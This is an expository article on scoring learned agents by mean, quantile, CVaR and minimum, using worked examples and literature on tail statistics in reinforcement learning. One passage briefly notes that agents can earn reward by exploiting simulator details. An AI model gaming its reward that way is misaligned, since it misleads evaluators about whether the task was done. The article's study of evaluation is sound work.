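# Worst-case and average-case evaluation of learned agents

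## What the mean, the tail average and the minimum each measure

Average-case and worst-case evaluation are two ways of scoring an agent, a computer program that has learned to act. Agents play games and steer robots. When a language model chooses the actions, they also edit code and manage databases. An average-case score is the agent's mean result over many trials. A worst-case score describes how badly the agent does in its poorest trials, in the surroundings that suit it least, or against someone trying to make it fail.

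*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes mean task success as the dominant way of evaluating AI agents. It also raises the standard worry that an agent can behave safely 99% of the time, cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, and still have a good average. Several other statistics capture that 1%, but they measure different things and can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

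### Agents, episodes and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. A robot's motors count as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action or into probabilities over actions.

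An episode (or rollout) is one complete trial from start to end, such as a play of a game or a trip through a maze. The return is the total reward the agent collects in it:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

where $T$ is the episode's last step. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that earns 1 for each soda can it picks up and −3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A shift with eight cans and one rescue has a return of 5. Whoever chose the −3 also decided how bad a flat battery looks in every statistic that anyone later computes from the returns, worst-case statistics included.

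A single policy has a distribution of returns across episodes, because the environment, the starting state or the policy itself may involve chance. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's objective as the expected sum of rewards, so in the standard formulation the agent learns to maximize the same mean return that people use to evaluate it.

Training adds a second source of randomness. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, and different seeds give different trained agents. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each agent it produces to an individual animal. The agents start with different random weights in their neural networks and then have different experiences during training. In the paper's example, 1,000 agents were trained with DQN, a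 standard algorithm, on a simulated task called Mountain Car. Their mean return was about −425, but the most common return was around −450, and some agents scored around −250.

### Worst over what?

In a hypothetical example, agent A returns 100 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the other 1%, while agent B returns 90 every time. A's mean is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−500) = 94 and B's is 90, so A is better on the mean, which is the usual score.

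It is tempting to add that A's worst case is −500 and leave it there. But the bad 1% could come from at least five places:

- Training runs. One seed in a hundred gives a policy that always scores −500, and the other 99 give policies that always score 100.
- Episodes of one fixed policy. Every trained copy carries the same 1% chance of failure each time it runs.
- Levels. A level is one concrete setting of the environment, such as one maze or one road layout. Perhaps A fails on one maze in a hundred, and fails there every time. (Some researchers score levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's own.)
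- Perturbed observations. A does well while its sensors read correctly and fails when a reading shifts slightly, which happens in 1% of episodes.
- Opponents. One opposing strategy in a hundred beats A.

In all five stories, 99% of the pooled episodes return 100 and 1% return −500, but the stories support very different claims. A's mean return on its worst level is −500 if A always fails on one particular maze, but 94, the same as on every other level, if the failures fall evenly across mazes. Likewise, the worst seed's mean return is −500 in the first story and 94 in the second. With opponents, even the 1% is unreliable, since a rival who has studied A will play the winning strategy in every game. So "the worst case is −500" is ambiguous unless the report states the range over which the worst case is taken and what the figure averages over within that range.

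Some evaluation schemes score different sources of variation separately. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compute one risk score across training runs and another across rollouts of a fixed policy, along with scores for sudden or prolonged drops in performance during a single training run. Rabanser and colleagues score language-model agents on repeated attempts under identical conditions separately from attempts under tool failures, altered interfaces or reworded instructions. For the repeated attempts, others use pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks, so even a perfect score on their robustness measures would not measure how an agent performs under attack.

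The size of the range matters as much as its kind. Letting an adversary change a camera image slightly is a meaningful test, but letting it show the agent the same picture at every step effectively blinds the agent, and almost any agent will then perform very badly.

### Five statistics for the same returns

The mean return is $\mathbb{E}[G]$, which evaluators estimate by averaging the returns of $n$ episodes. Every episode counts equally, so a rare disaster lowers the mean only by its frequency times its size.

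The α-quantile is the value below which a fraction α of outcomes falls. To cover cases where many episodes share exactly the same return, the definition needs a little more care:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(G \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

For α = 5%, agent A's quantile is 100, because only 1% of its episodes score −500 or less, and the next score up is 100, which every episode scores at or below. This is higher than B's 90 and does not reflect A's failures. Finance calls this statistic value at risk, usually with the sign flipped so that losses are positive. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that it gives the smallest loss among the worst 5% of cases and does not depend on how serious the rest are. If A's failures scored −5 million instead of −500, its 5% quantile would still be 100.

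A quantile can also make two episodes together look riskier than the sum of the two taken separately. Agent A's 1.5% quantile is again 100 for a single episode, so the quantiles of two independent episodes sum to 200. But the chance that at least one of the two fails is 1.99%, so the 1.5% quantile of their combined return is −400. Acerbi and Tasche regard this defect as disqualifying in a measure of risk.

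Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, replaces the edge of the tail with its average. It is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the definition that works for every distribution is the average of all the quantiles below α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u \, du$$

For A at 5%, the quantiles are −500 for the first 1% and 100 for the next 4%, so the average is (0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = −20. Finance also uses the name expected shortfall. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proved that the two names refer to the same quantity when both are carefully defined.

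The answer depends heavily on α, the share of worst episodes being averaged. For any α of 1% or more, A's CVaR is 100 − 6/α, with α written as a fraction. That gives −500 at 1%, −200 at 2%, 40 at 10%, and 94 at 100%, where CVaR is the mean over all episodes. A draws level with B at α = 60%, so B scores higher at any smaller α and A at any larger one. The right α can't be derived mathematically and has to be chosen by judging how much bad luck the user can tolerate.

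The observed minimum is the lowest return in the episodes someone actually ran:

$$m_n = \min(G_1, \dots, G_n)$$

The minimum is easy to report but hard to interpret, because it depends on the number of episodes $n$ as well as on the agent. Agent A's minimum will be 100 in about 90% of ten-episode tests, about 37% of hundred-episode tests, and less than 1% of five-hundred-episode tests. More testing can lower the minimum but never raise it, so an agent can look worse than an identical one that has been tested less.

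The minimum over an uncertainty set drops probabilities from the outer choice altogether. The set $U$ contains the levels, perturbations or opponents under consideration, and the score is the agent's mean return in the least favorable member:

$$\min_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}[G \mid u]$$

How often that member would turn up in practice plays no part. (A robust Markov decision process puts the same kind of minimum into the problem the agent has to solve.) The quantity inside need not be a mean. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, study

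$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right], \quad \beta < 0$$

Here an adversary adds an error $\delta_t$ to the agent's observation at each step $t$ without changing the true state, and the budget $\epsilon$ caps the total size of the errors over the episode. When β is close to zero, the expression with the logarithm is approximately the mean return plus β/2 times its variance. Since β is negative, more variable returns lower the score. The formula therefore scores the agent under the most harmful errors the budget allows and also penalizes the randomness that remains in its return.

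| Statistic | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 94 | 90 |
| 5% quantile | 100 | 90 |
| 5% CVaR | −20 | 90 |
| Lowest possible return | −500 | 90 |

### Why a common CVaR formula gives 94

Many papers write CVaR in a shorter form, as the mean of the returns at or below the quantile:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid G \le q_\alpha]$$

Chan and colleagues define the tail average as the mean over episodes at or below the quantile $q_\alpha$. This is correct for a smooth distribution, because exactly a fraction α of episodes lies at or below $q_\alpha$. Agent A's distribution is not smooth, because it has a lump at 100, and its 5% quantile is also 100. Every episode is at or below 100, so the formula averages all of them and gives the plain mean, 94, instead of the mean of the worst 5%.

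Acerbi and Tasche's remedy is to subtract the surplus. When more than a fraction α of outcomes lies at or below the quantile, the extra outcomes all sit at the quantile itself, so one can remove them exactly:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\mathbf{1}_{\{G \le q_\alpha\}}\big] - q_\alpha\big(P(G \le q_\alpha) - \alpha\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For A this is (94 − 100 × 0.95) / 0.05 = −20, as before.

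The short formula can also jump when α changes slightly. For agent A, raising α from 1% to 1.1% changes its result from −500 to 94, while true CVaR changes only from −500 to about −445. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR changes continuously with α for any distribution.

Tied returns are common in the tasks people set for agents. Sutton and Barto give the natural rewards for chess as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so only three returns are possible. A task that an agent either completes or fails has two. The safe procedure with real data is to sort the returns and average the lowest α × n of them, rounding down. If 100 episodes of agent A contain one failure, the worst five are −500 and four returns of 100, which average −20. Code that instead averages every return at or below the fifth-lowest will include all 100 episodes and give 94.

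### Sample, search or prove

An evaluator can get a worst-case figure by sampling episodes and looking at the tail, searching for bad cases on purpose, or proving a bound that no case can breach.

Sampling means running the agent on episodes from a stated distribution and computing a tail statistic from the results. It is the only one of the three methods that measures how often failures happen without further modeling. Its estimates of the mean and of CVaR, the tail average, can be too high or too low, but they are more likely to be too optimistic when failures are rare and samples are small. For example, in training runs reported by Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs on a task called PuddleWorld ended with very low performance, so a batch of ten runs had roughly a 60% chance of containing none of them. The observed minimum can err only by being too optimistic, because the worst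 episode in a sample is never worse than the worst possible episode.

A search looks for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that treat the agent as a black box in a simulator and adjust the disturbances around it, guided by a measure of danger such as how closely two aircraft pass. Any failure found is real, at least in the simulator, so the true worst case is at least that bad and may be worse. Any error in the estimated worst case therefore makes the agent look better than it is. A search that finds no failure adds only some confidence in the agent, though a larger search adds more. A search that finds agent A's −500 has found the right minimum, but it does not show whether that failure occurs one time in a hundred or one in a billion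 unless the evaluator also supplies a model of how likely each disturbance is.

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) describes certification in this setting as proving a lower bound on the worst-case total reward. The true worst case can be better than this bound but not worse, so any error in the bound makes the agent look worse than it is. The exact minimum over all permitted observation errors is too hard to compute, so Li and colleagues minimize over a larger, mathematically simpler set that contains those errors. The minimum over the larger set can only be equal or lower, which makes the bound safe to rely on, though it may be far too pessimistic.

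Li and colleagues note that researchers have answered practical defenses with new attacks built to defeat them, whereas a valid proven bound covers every attack in the set, including those nobody has invented yet. However, Corso and colleagues observe that formal proof has to consider every possible execution and that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it, so testing is often the only feasible option.

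When a search and a proof address the same statistic over the same uncertainty set, they bracket the truth:

$$\text{proven bound} \;\le\; \text{true worst case} \;\le\; \text{worst case found}$$

Suppose a proof shows that agent A never scores below −800, and the lowest score a search has found is 100. The true minimum could be anywhere between −800 and 100, and a better proof or a search that finds a lower score would narrow that range. The range is valid only if the proof and the search cover the same set of conditions. For example, a proof that covers only small sensor errors doesn't rule out an opponent who beats the agent every time.

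## Why a mean can mislead, and when it is enough

Measuring an agent's worst behavior takes more work than averaging its returns, so an evaluator needs a reason to do it. Patterson and colleagues give two examples where worst-case performance may be better to report. An agent learning to land a helicopter should never crash it once the learning phase is over. In medicine, almost every patient should get reasonable treatment, but an agent can maximize the average by treating some patients very well and others very badly.

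The general argument behind these examples has four premises:

1. Some failures cost far more than the reward function records.
2. The test distribution weights cases differently from deployment.
3. Some losses cannot be undone, or averaged out over later trials.
4. Two agents with equal means can differ in all of these respects.

If the premises hold, a user who sees only the means may not be able to tell which of two agents to choose.

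### How failures escape the average

A reward function is someone's guess at what matters, so it can understate how bad a failure is, and the setup of an experiment can understate it further. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must climb out of a valley, and the agent loses a point for every step it takes. The original versions had no time limit, and agents took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. Later versions stop each episode after 200 steps, so an agent that would never have escaped scores −200, about the same as one that needed 201 steps. When Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the shorter limits raised its mean and hid much of its variability. In another simulated task, Lunar Lander, some of their trained agents flew off into the distance and kept losing points until the time limit stopped them, so their recorded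 losses depended on the limit.

Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, argue that an agent's expected value over a set of test scenarios is weak evidence about how it will behave outside them. Their agent played a strategy game by looking two steps ahead with a learned model of the game. They gave AI researchers a tool for searching the agent's predictions for mistakes, and the researchers found previously unknown flaws. The tool can catch errors such as predicting some chance of winning from a position the agent has already lost. Such errors might make no difference in the test games but still cause a rare, serious failure later. The study did not measure failures after deployment, so it shows only that an agent with a good average can still have flaws of this kind.

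A mean can also mislead when losses are irreversible. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) includes a simulated helicopter that has to hover for 6,000 steps, and a crash ends the episode early. The simulator starts the next episode with an intact helicopter, but someone who owns only one real helicopter can't try again after wrecking it.

The effect on a ranking can be large. Agent A from the earlier example returns 100 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the other 1%, and agent B always returns 90. Now suppose that A's failure destroys the only machine, so that no more episodes are possible. A reaches its $k$-th episode with probability $0.99^{k-1}$, so its expected total over a job of $N$ episodes is

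$$94 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^N}{0.01}$$

while B's total is $90N$. A is ahead for jobs of up to nine episodes. At ten, B takes the lead by 900 to 899, and at a hundred the totals are 9,000 and about 5,960.

The same arithmetic shows how agents with equal means can come apart. Let agent C return 94 in every episode, which is also A's mean:

| What changes after the test | Agent A | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
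| Nothing | 94 | 94 |
| A failure really returns −1,500 | 84 | 94 |
| Failures are twice as common | 88 | 94 |
| A failure ends a ten-episode job | 899 in total | 940 in total |

Large gaps between the mean and the tail also appear in experiments. On a helicopter navigation task in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), the standard algorithm DQN had a mean of 0.22, but the worst tenth of its results averaged −1. Two other algorithms in the paper were designed to improve safely on an existing policy. At their best settings, the worst tenth of their results averaged higher than the existing policy's mean.

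### The objection from expected utility

A defender of the mean can accept all of this and still deny that averaging is at fault. If a crash does harm equivalent to 1,500 units of reward, the reward function should subtract 1,500. If deployment will involve more fog than the test did, the evaluator should test in more fog. If a crash ends the whole job, each episode should cover the whole job, as in the calculation above that put B ahead. Once the reward measures everything that matters and the test distribution is right, the expected return already weights every failure by its severity and probability, so a further penalty for bad tails would count the same failures twice.

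This is expected utility theory applied to agents. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its standard form in the 1940s. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and an observer can infer it from the gambles that person accepts. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives the example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The chance is worth only $1 on average, but buying it shows that this person values $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5.

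The same method can assign a value to a crash. If an evaluator is indifferent between a certain 90 and a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of a crash, they have implicitly valued the crash at −900. Expected utility theory can therefore represent a strong dislike of disasters without a special rule.

Harsanyi was attacking maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A New Yorker might have two job offers: a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a bad job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying, however safe the plane or good the Chicago job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi's underlying objection is that maximin makes a decision depend entirely on an unlikely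 event, no matter how unlikely.

Agents A and B make it possible to check both sides of the argument with numbers. If A fails with probability $p$ and a failure returns $-L$, its mean is $100 - p(100 + L)$, so A beats B on the mean as long as

$$p\,(100 + L) < 10$$

At the measured failure rate of 1%, the ranking reverses if a failure costs more than 900, which is 1.8 times the 500 in the reward function. If 500 is the right cost, the ranking reverses when more than about 1.7% of episodes fail. Smaller errors can also reverse it in combination. For example, B has the higher mean if failures are a third more frequent than measured and a third more costly than assumed. The mean is therefore enough to choose between the agents only if the cost and probability of failure are known fairly accurately.

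The minimum has the opposite fault, because it is hardly affected by how often an agent fails or by its normal return. If A failed once in a billion episodes, its mean would be almost exactly 100, but B would still have the better minimum. Harsanyi adds that people who use maximin, which picks the option with the best minimum, don't escape probabilities, since they act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. For example, if A's normal return rose from 100 to 10,000 and its failures stayed at −500, someone who still chose B would be acting as if A failed more than 94% of the time.

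### What Wald and Rawls had in mind

Harsanyi's job example doesn't quite fit how the statistician Abraham Wald used worst cases. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a biography in an online history of mathematics, traces the idea to a 1939 paper in which Wald defined minimax decision rules. These rules apply the same idea to losses by making the largest loss as small as possible.

In one example from Wald (1950), *Statistical Decision Functions*, someone has to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting a sample, without knowing what share of the batch is defective. One kind of solution gives each possible share a weight and minimizes the weighted average of the risk. A minimax solution minimizes the highest risk across all possible shares. But Wald defines risk as an expected loss, averaged over the samples that could be drawn, so even the minimax solution takes the worst case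 only over the unknown share.

If an evaluator knows only that A fails in between 0.5% and 1.5% of episodes, A's lowest possible mean is 91, and A still beats B. If the range extends to 2%, A's lowest mean is 88 and B wins. Similarly, a New Yorker who is sure that the chance of a crash is below some tiny figure could follow Wald's rule and still take the plane. The rule gives Harsanyi's absurd result only if the set of possible distributions includes one where a crash is very likely.

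The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in a thought experiment about justice, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what their own place in it will be. Mandle (2015) explains in *Maximin rule of choice* that Rawls accepted that the rule is a poor guide to uncertain choices in general. Three features of the thought experiment make the rule's caution reasonable there: the people choosing have no basis for assigning probabilities, they care much more about protecting their basic interests than about gains beyond that, and some options could leave those interests unprotected.

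Landing a helicopter has two of these features. A slightly smoother landing is worth little next to avoiding a crash, and a crash is below any acceptable minimum. But test flights usually provide some information about how often crashes happen, so complete ignorance is rare. Harsanyi goes further and argues that maximin leads to sensible decisions only when maximizing expected utility would lead to nearly the same ones. In the article's postscript, he still accepts maximin as an approximation, for instance in calculating income tax rates, because it requires less detail about how much people value money.

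The medical example also raises a question about fairness. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) stresses that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. If an agent treated one group of patients badly every time, there would be no uncertainty, and the objection would be to who is harmed. Harsanyi rejected the fairness version as well. Suppose there is one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under a rule that always favors the worst-off person, the cancer patient gets the dose and gains a few months, while the other patient dies. Scoring a medical agent by its worst patient outcome has a related flaw, since perhaps no treatment could have saved that patient. Results for each group of patients would show unfair treatment more clearly.

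### Why report the tail anyway

The expected-utility objection depends on a correct reward and a correct distribution, and evaluators seldom have either. Returns in most tests are points a designer chose, and nobody has checked them against the gambles users would accept. If the scoring software raised every return below −100 to −100, agent A's mean would rise from 94 to 98 with no change in its behavior. Lam and colleagues also warn that agents can earn reward by exploiting details of the simulator, so a high return may not mean that the agent did the task.

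Correcting the reward function is a good idea, but it can't fully solve the problem when many people will use the same agent. A crash matters very little to the owner of a toy drone and a great deal to the operator of an air ambulance, so no single mean can be right for both.

Probabilities are often unknown too. Harsanyi argues that anyone who has to choose is using probabilities, whether or not they admit it. Suppose someone is offered a free choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Taking the first bet reveals a belief that the chance of winning is at least a half, and taking the second reveals a belief that it is at most a half. This argument works well against a decision maker who refuses to estimate the chance of a crash. It has less force when an evaluator is publishing results for readers who hold different beliefs and will use the agent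 in different places. The evaluator may also have only a rough estimate to offer, because confirming that a failure rate is very low can take an enormous number of trials.

These problems give a good reason to report the tail, one that Harsanyi could accept: it helps readers calculate expected utility when their assumptions differ from the evaluator's. A reader who knows that 1% of A's episodes return −500 and the rest return 100 can substitute a different return for failures, or a different failure rate, and work out a new mean, which is impossible from the mean of 94 alone.

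The mean's flaws don't justify ranking agents by their minimum. Not knowing how likely a crash is gives no reason to treat it as certain. A helicopter can avoid every crash by never taking off, and agents that train against adversaries can become too cautious to be useful. In the hovering experiments in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, one algorithm had an adjustable level of risk while learning. It caused no crashes at low and medium settings, but it performed weakly. The paper shows both results by reporting crashes and total reward side by side.

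The mean is sometimes enough. Patterson and colleagues suggest that reporting it alone may be sensible when the environment is highly random and causes most of the variation in results. That condition isn't sufficient, because agent A's disasters could also come from chance in the environment. The score must also reflect how bad each outcome is, and a loss must not affect later trials. For example, the mean is enough for a chess program playing a long series of games against typical opponents, if only the numbers of wins, draws and losses matter. The score fully reflects how bad a defeat is, and the next game starts afresh. The minimum would be almost useless here, because it is the same for every program that ever loses a game.

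### What counts as catastrophic

Tail statistics describe how bad the worst results are, but they don't determine which results count as catastrophic. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a formal definition intended to separate catastrophes from results that are merely suboptimal, since an agent can be far from optimal and still do a lot of good.

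The definition starts with the baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, which is the expected return, judged by the designer's preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that performs below this baseline does harm, but the harm may be as minor as knocking over a vase, so the definition needs a second reference point to show how large the harm is.

The second point is the orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, which is the expected return of a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's reward function. The sequence follows the simplest possible distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The reasoning is that the world now suits people unusually well, partly because they have long worked to improve it and partly because they evolved to live in it. A state unrelated to their preferences would lack those benefits.

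Performance $V$ is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

When the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, η is the fraction of the gap between them that the agent has removed. At η = 0 the agent is no better than having no agent, and at η = 1 it has removed the whole gap.

Marklund and colleagues work through an example on a 48-by-48 grid, where the designer has one favorite square and one most hated square. Rewards are high near the favorite and low near the hated one. People have already moved the state fairly close to the favorite square and will keep moving it closer if no agent interferes. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the expected improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because rewards average zero for a square chosen without regard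 to the designer's wishes. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic, because it would have destroyed half the gap between these two values. An agent with an expected return of 7.7 would have destroyed only about 1% of the gap, which is closer to breaking a vase than to causing a catastrophe.

The paper is about the danger that an AI system pursues a goal unrelated to what people want and causes a catastrophe as a by-product. It therefore doesn't use the worst possible value as the reference, since that is what an agent would achieve if it knew exactly what people wanted and set out to do the opposite. The paper compares the by-product case to people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but much less bad than deliberately torturing them.

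A designer in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks, might want a beautiful city and have a phobia of spiders. For this designer, the worst possible world is a city where every building looks like a giant spider. If the world has a billion cells and 440 types of block, filling the cells at random would almost certainly produce neither beautiful buildings nor spider-shaped ones. Losing the beautiful city would still be a catastrophe, even though the spider city would be far worse.

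A scale that runs down to the worst case can therefore make a disastrous outcome look moderate. In the grid example, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so every return lies between −10 and 10. If that range were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the baseline would score 0.89, and losing everything that people had built up would still score 0.5.

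Another common choice is to set zero at the score of an agent that acts at random. Marklund and colleagues point out that such an agent would barely change a Minecraft world, so its value would be only slightly below the baseline. In other environments, random actions could be disastrous, which makes this reference point hard to interpret.

Their own definition has limits. The Minecraft argument is informal, and which distribution is simplest depends on the programming language. One could construct a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though the paper treats such cases as pathological. The definition is also only meaningful when the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, which the authors expect in realistic cases but cannot guarantee.

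A more serious limit for anyone interested in rare failures is that $V$ is itself a mean, taken over the designer's uncertainty and the different agents that the design process might produce. In the grid example, a process that achieved 8 in 99% of cases and 0 in the other 1% would have a performance of 7.92. That is above the baseline, so the process would not count as catastrophic to any degree, even though one case in a hundred loses all the value the definition is meant to protect. An evaluator could go beyond the paper's proposal by applying the threshold to each case separately and reporting how often agents fall below it.

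## Tail statistics across training runs and episodes

An evaluator can usually compute a tail statistic for a learned agent from the returns of many episodes of one trained policy, or from the final scores of several training runs. Episodes tend to take little compute, but training runs can take a great deal. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, estimate that five runs on each of 50 or so Atari video games take more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. Most researchers settle for three to ten runs per task. Such a small sample gives little information about the tail, which causes much of the disagreement over how to treat bad runs.

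### Measuring reliability in three places

Chan and colleagues measure two aspects of reliability, dispersion and risk, within a training run, across training runs, and across episodes of a finished policy. They measure dispersion with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The IQR excludes the best and worst quarters of the results, so they pair it with CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction of results.

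| Where results vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within one training run | IQR of changes in score, in a sliding window | CVaR of changes in score; CVaR of drawdown |
| Across training runs | IQR of the runs' smoothed scores | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Across episodes of a fixed policy | IQR of returns | CVaR of returns |

An algorithm whose performance improves steadily from 0 to 100 during training varies a lot, but it is not unreliable. The scores for variation over time in the top row therefore use changes in performance from one evaluation to the next.

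Changes alone can miss a slow decline, so there is also a score for drawdown, a term from finance for the drop from the highest point so far. If $P_t$ is the agent's performance at evaluation $t$, its drawdown is

$$D_t = P_t - \max_{s \le t} P_s$$

Suppose an agent scores 0, 40, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 90 at seven evaluations. It never loses more than 10 points from one evaluation to the next, but its drawdown reaches −30 when it scores 50 after a peak of 80. If the agent is learning while it controls real equipment, that slump matters even though the run ends with its best score.

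Different tasks have different reward scales, so Chan and colleagues divide each reliability score by a measure of the algorithm's performance. For scores measured during training, they use the gap between the algorithm's starting performance and its 95th percentile performance. For scores of a finished policy, they use the policy's median performance. They then rank the algorithms within each task and average the ranks across tasks.

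Dividing by the median can give the policy with the higher median a worse risk score, even when its bad episodes are just as good. For example, if two policies both average 50 in their worst 5% of episodes but have medians of 100 and 60, their risk scores are 0.5 and 0.83. Ranking also discards the size of every difference, so a mean rank can't show whether an algorithm's bad episodes are tolerable.

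The paper uses a permutation test to check whether a gap in mean rank could be due to chance. If two algorithms were equally reliable, it wouldn't matter which of them produced a given run. For risk across runs, for example, the test pools the two algorithms' runs on each task, randomly splits them into two groups, and recalculates the scores, ranks and gap. After many reshuffles, the p-value is the share of reshuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. Five algorithms make ten pairs, some of which may look different by chance, so the paper also corrects for multiple comparisons.

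### The best median did not bring the best tail

Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task and 30 test rollouts of each final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, at about the same level. SAC beat TD3 on every reliability score during training, but both did relatively poorly on dispersion and risk after training. Dividing by a high median could explain some of the poor risk scores, but not the poor dispersion scores, because it makes a spread look smaller.

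The Atari comparison covered 60 games and four algorithms from the DQN family. Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability scores. Each game had only five training runs, so for any α up to 20%, CVaR across runs was the result of the worst run.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared IQN with Rainbow on Atari. They pooled all runs on all games and found that fewer of IQN's runs than Rainbow's cleared low score thresholds. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' result, though it seems to be the reverse. Chan and colleagues rank reliability within each game, while the low scores in a pool of many games come largely from the games an algorithm is bad at. An algorithm that consistently scores low on a game can therefore rank as reliable on that game and still add low scores to the pool.

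The lower tail across runs also depends on what the experimenter allows to vary. Chan and colleagues tuned the algorithms' settings for each robot task before measuring anything. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) looked for algorithms that work well with little or no tuning, so they drew the settings at random for each run. Including runs with poor settings probably makes the tail look much worse, but this is the relevant tail for someone who lacks the resources to tune.

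### Discarding the worst quarter

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing results with the interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the tail. The IQM is calculated by pooling the scores from all runs on all tasks, discarding the lowest and highest quarters, and averaging the rest.

A few games can dominate a plain mean. On James Bond, for example, two of the algorithms they examined scored above 50 on a scale where a typical human scores 1. The median avoids that problem, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting it. The median is also noisy. In a case study, they trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller batches from the results to see how much chance could affect a published score. Even with 50 runs, the uncertainty in the median was substantial. When they artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, it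 took about 25 runs to detect the improvement with the median, and a 10% improvement took about 100. The IQM needed far fewer runs and gave much narrower intervals.

Luck of this kind can easily produce a false result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings. When split into two groups of five, the runs gave significantly different average learning curves. If the groups had been presented as two different algorithms, one would have looked like an improvement on the other.

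The IQM hides rare failures. If agent A's failures all come from one bad seed in a hundred, its IQM is 100. If 24 seeds in a hundred failed, the mean would fall to −44, but the IQM would still be 100 and agent A would still rank above agent B.

On a suite of tasks, the IQM can exclude every score from some games. With 26 games and five runs each, it discards the bottom 32 of the 130 scores, which is enough to cover all 30 runs on an agent's six worst games. If those runs are all discarded, the agent could get even worse at all six games without changing its IQM.

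Researchers also apply the IQM to single environments, where it trims only seeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses nine seeds in each environment, drops the two best and the two worst, and averages the middle five. Two of the nine runs could fail completely without affecting the reported figure.

Patterson and colleagues object to this use of the IQM. In a simple task called Cliff World, some of their DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Dropping those agents as outliers means ignoring the algorithm's shortcomings. They think the IQM makes more sense across a collection of games, where some are so easy or so hard that they distort the comparison.

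Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *Position* that anyone looking for algorithms that work reliably on each problem needs a measure that includes the lower tail. They choose the plain mean, partly for simplicity, so they are arguing against trimming rather than for CVaR.

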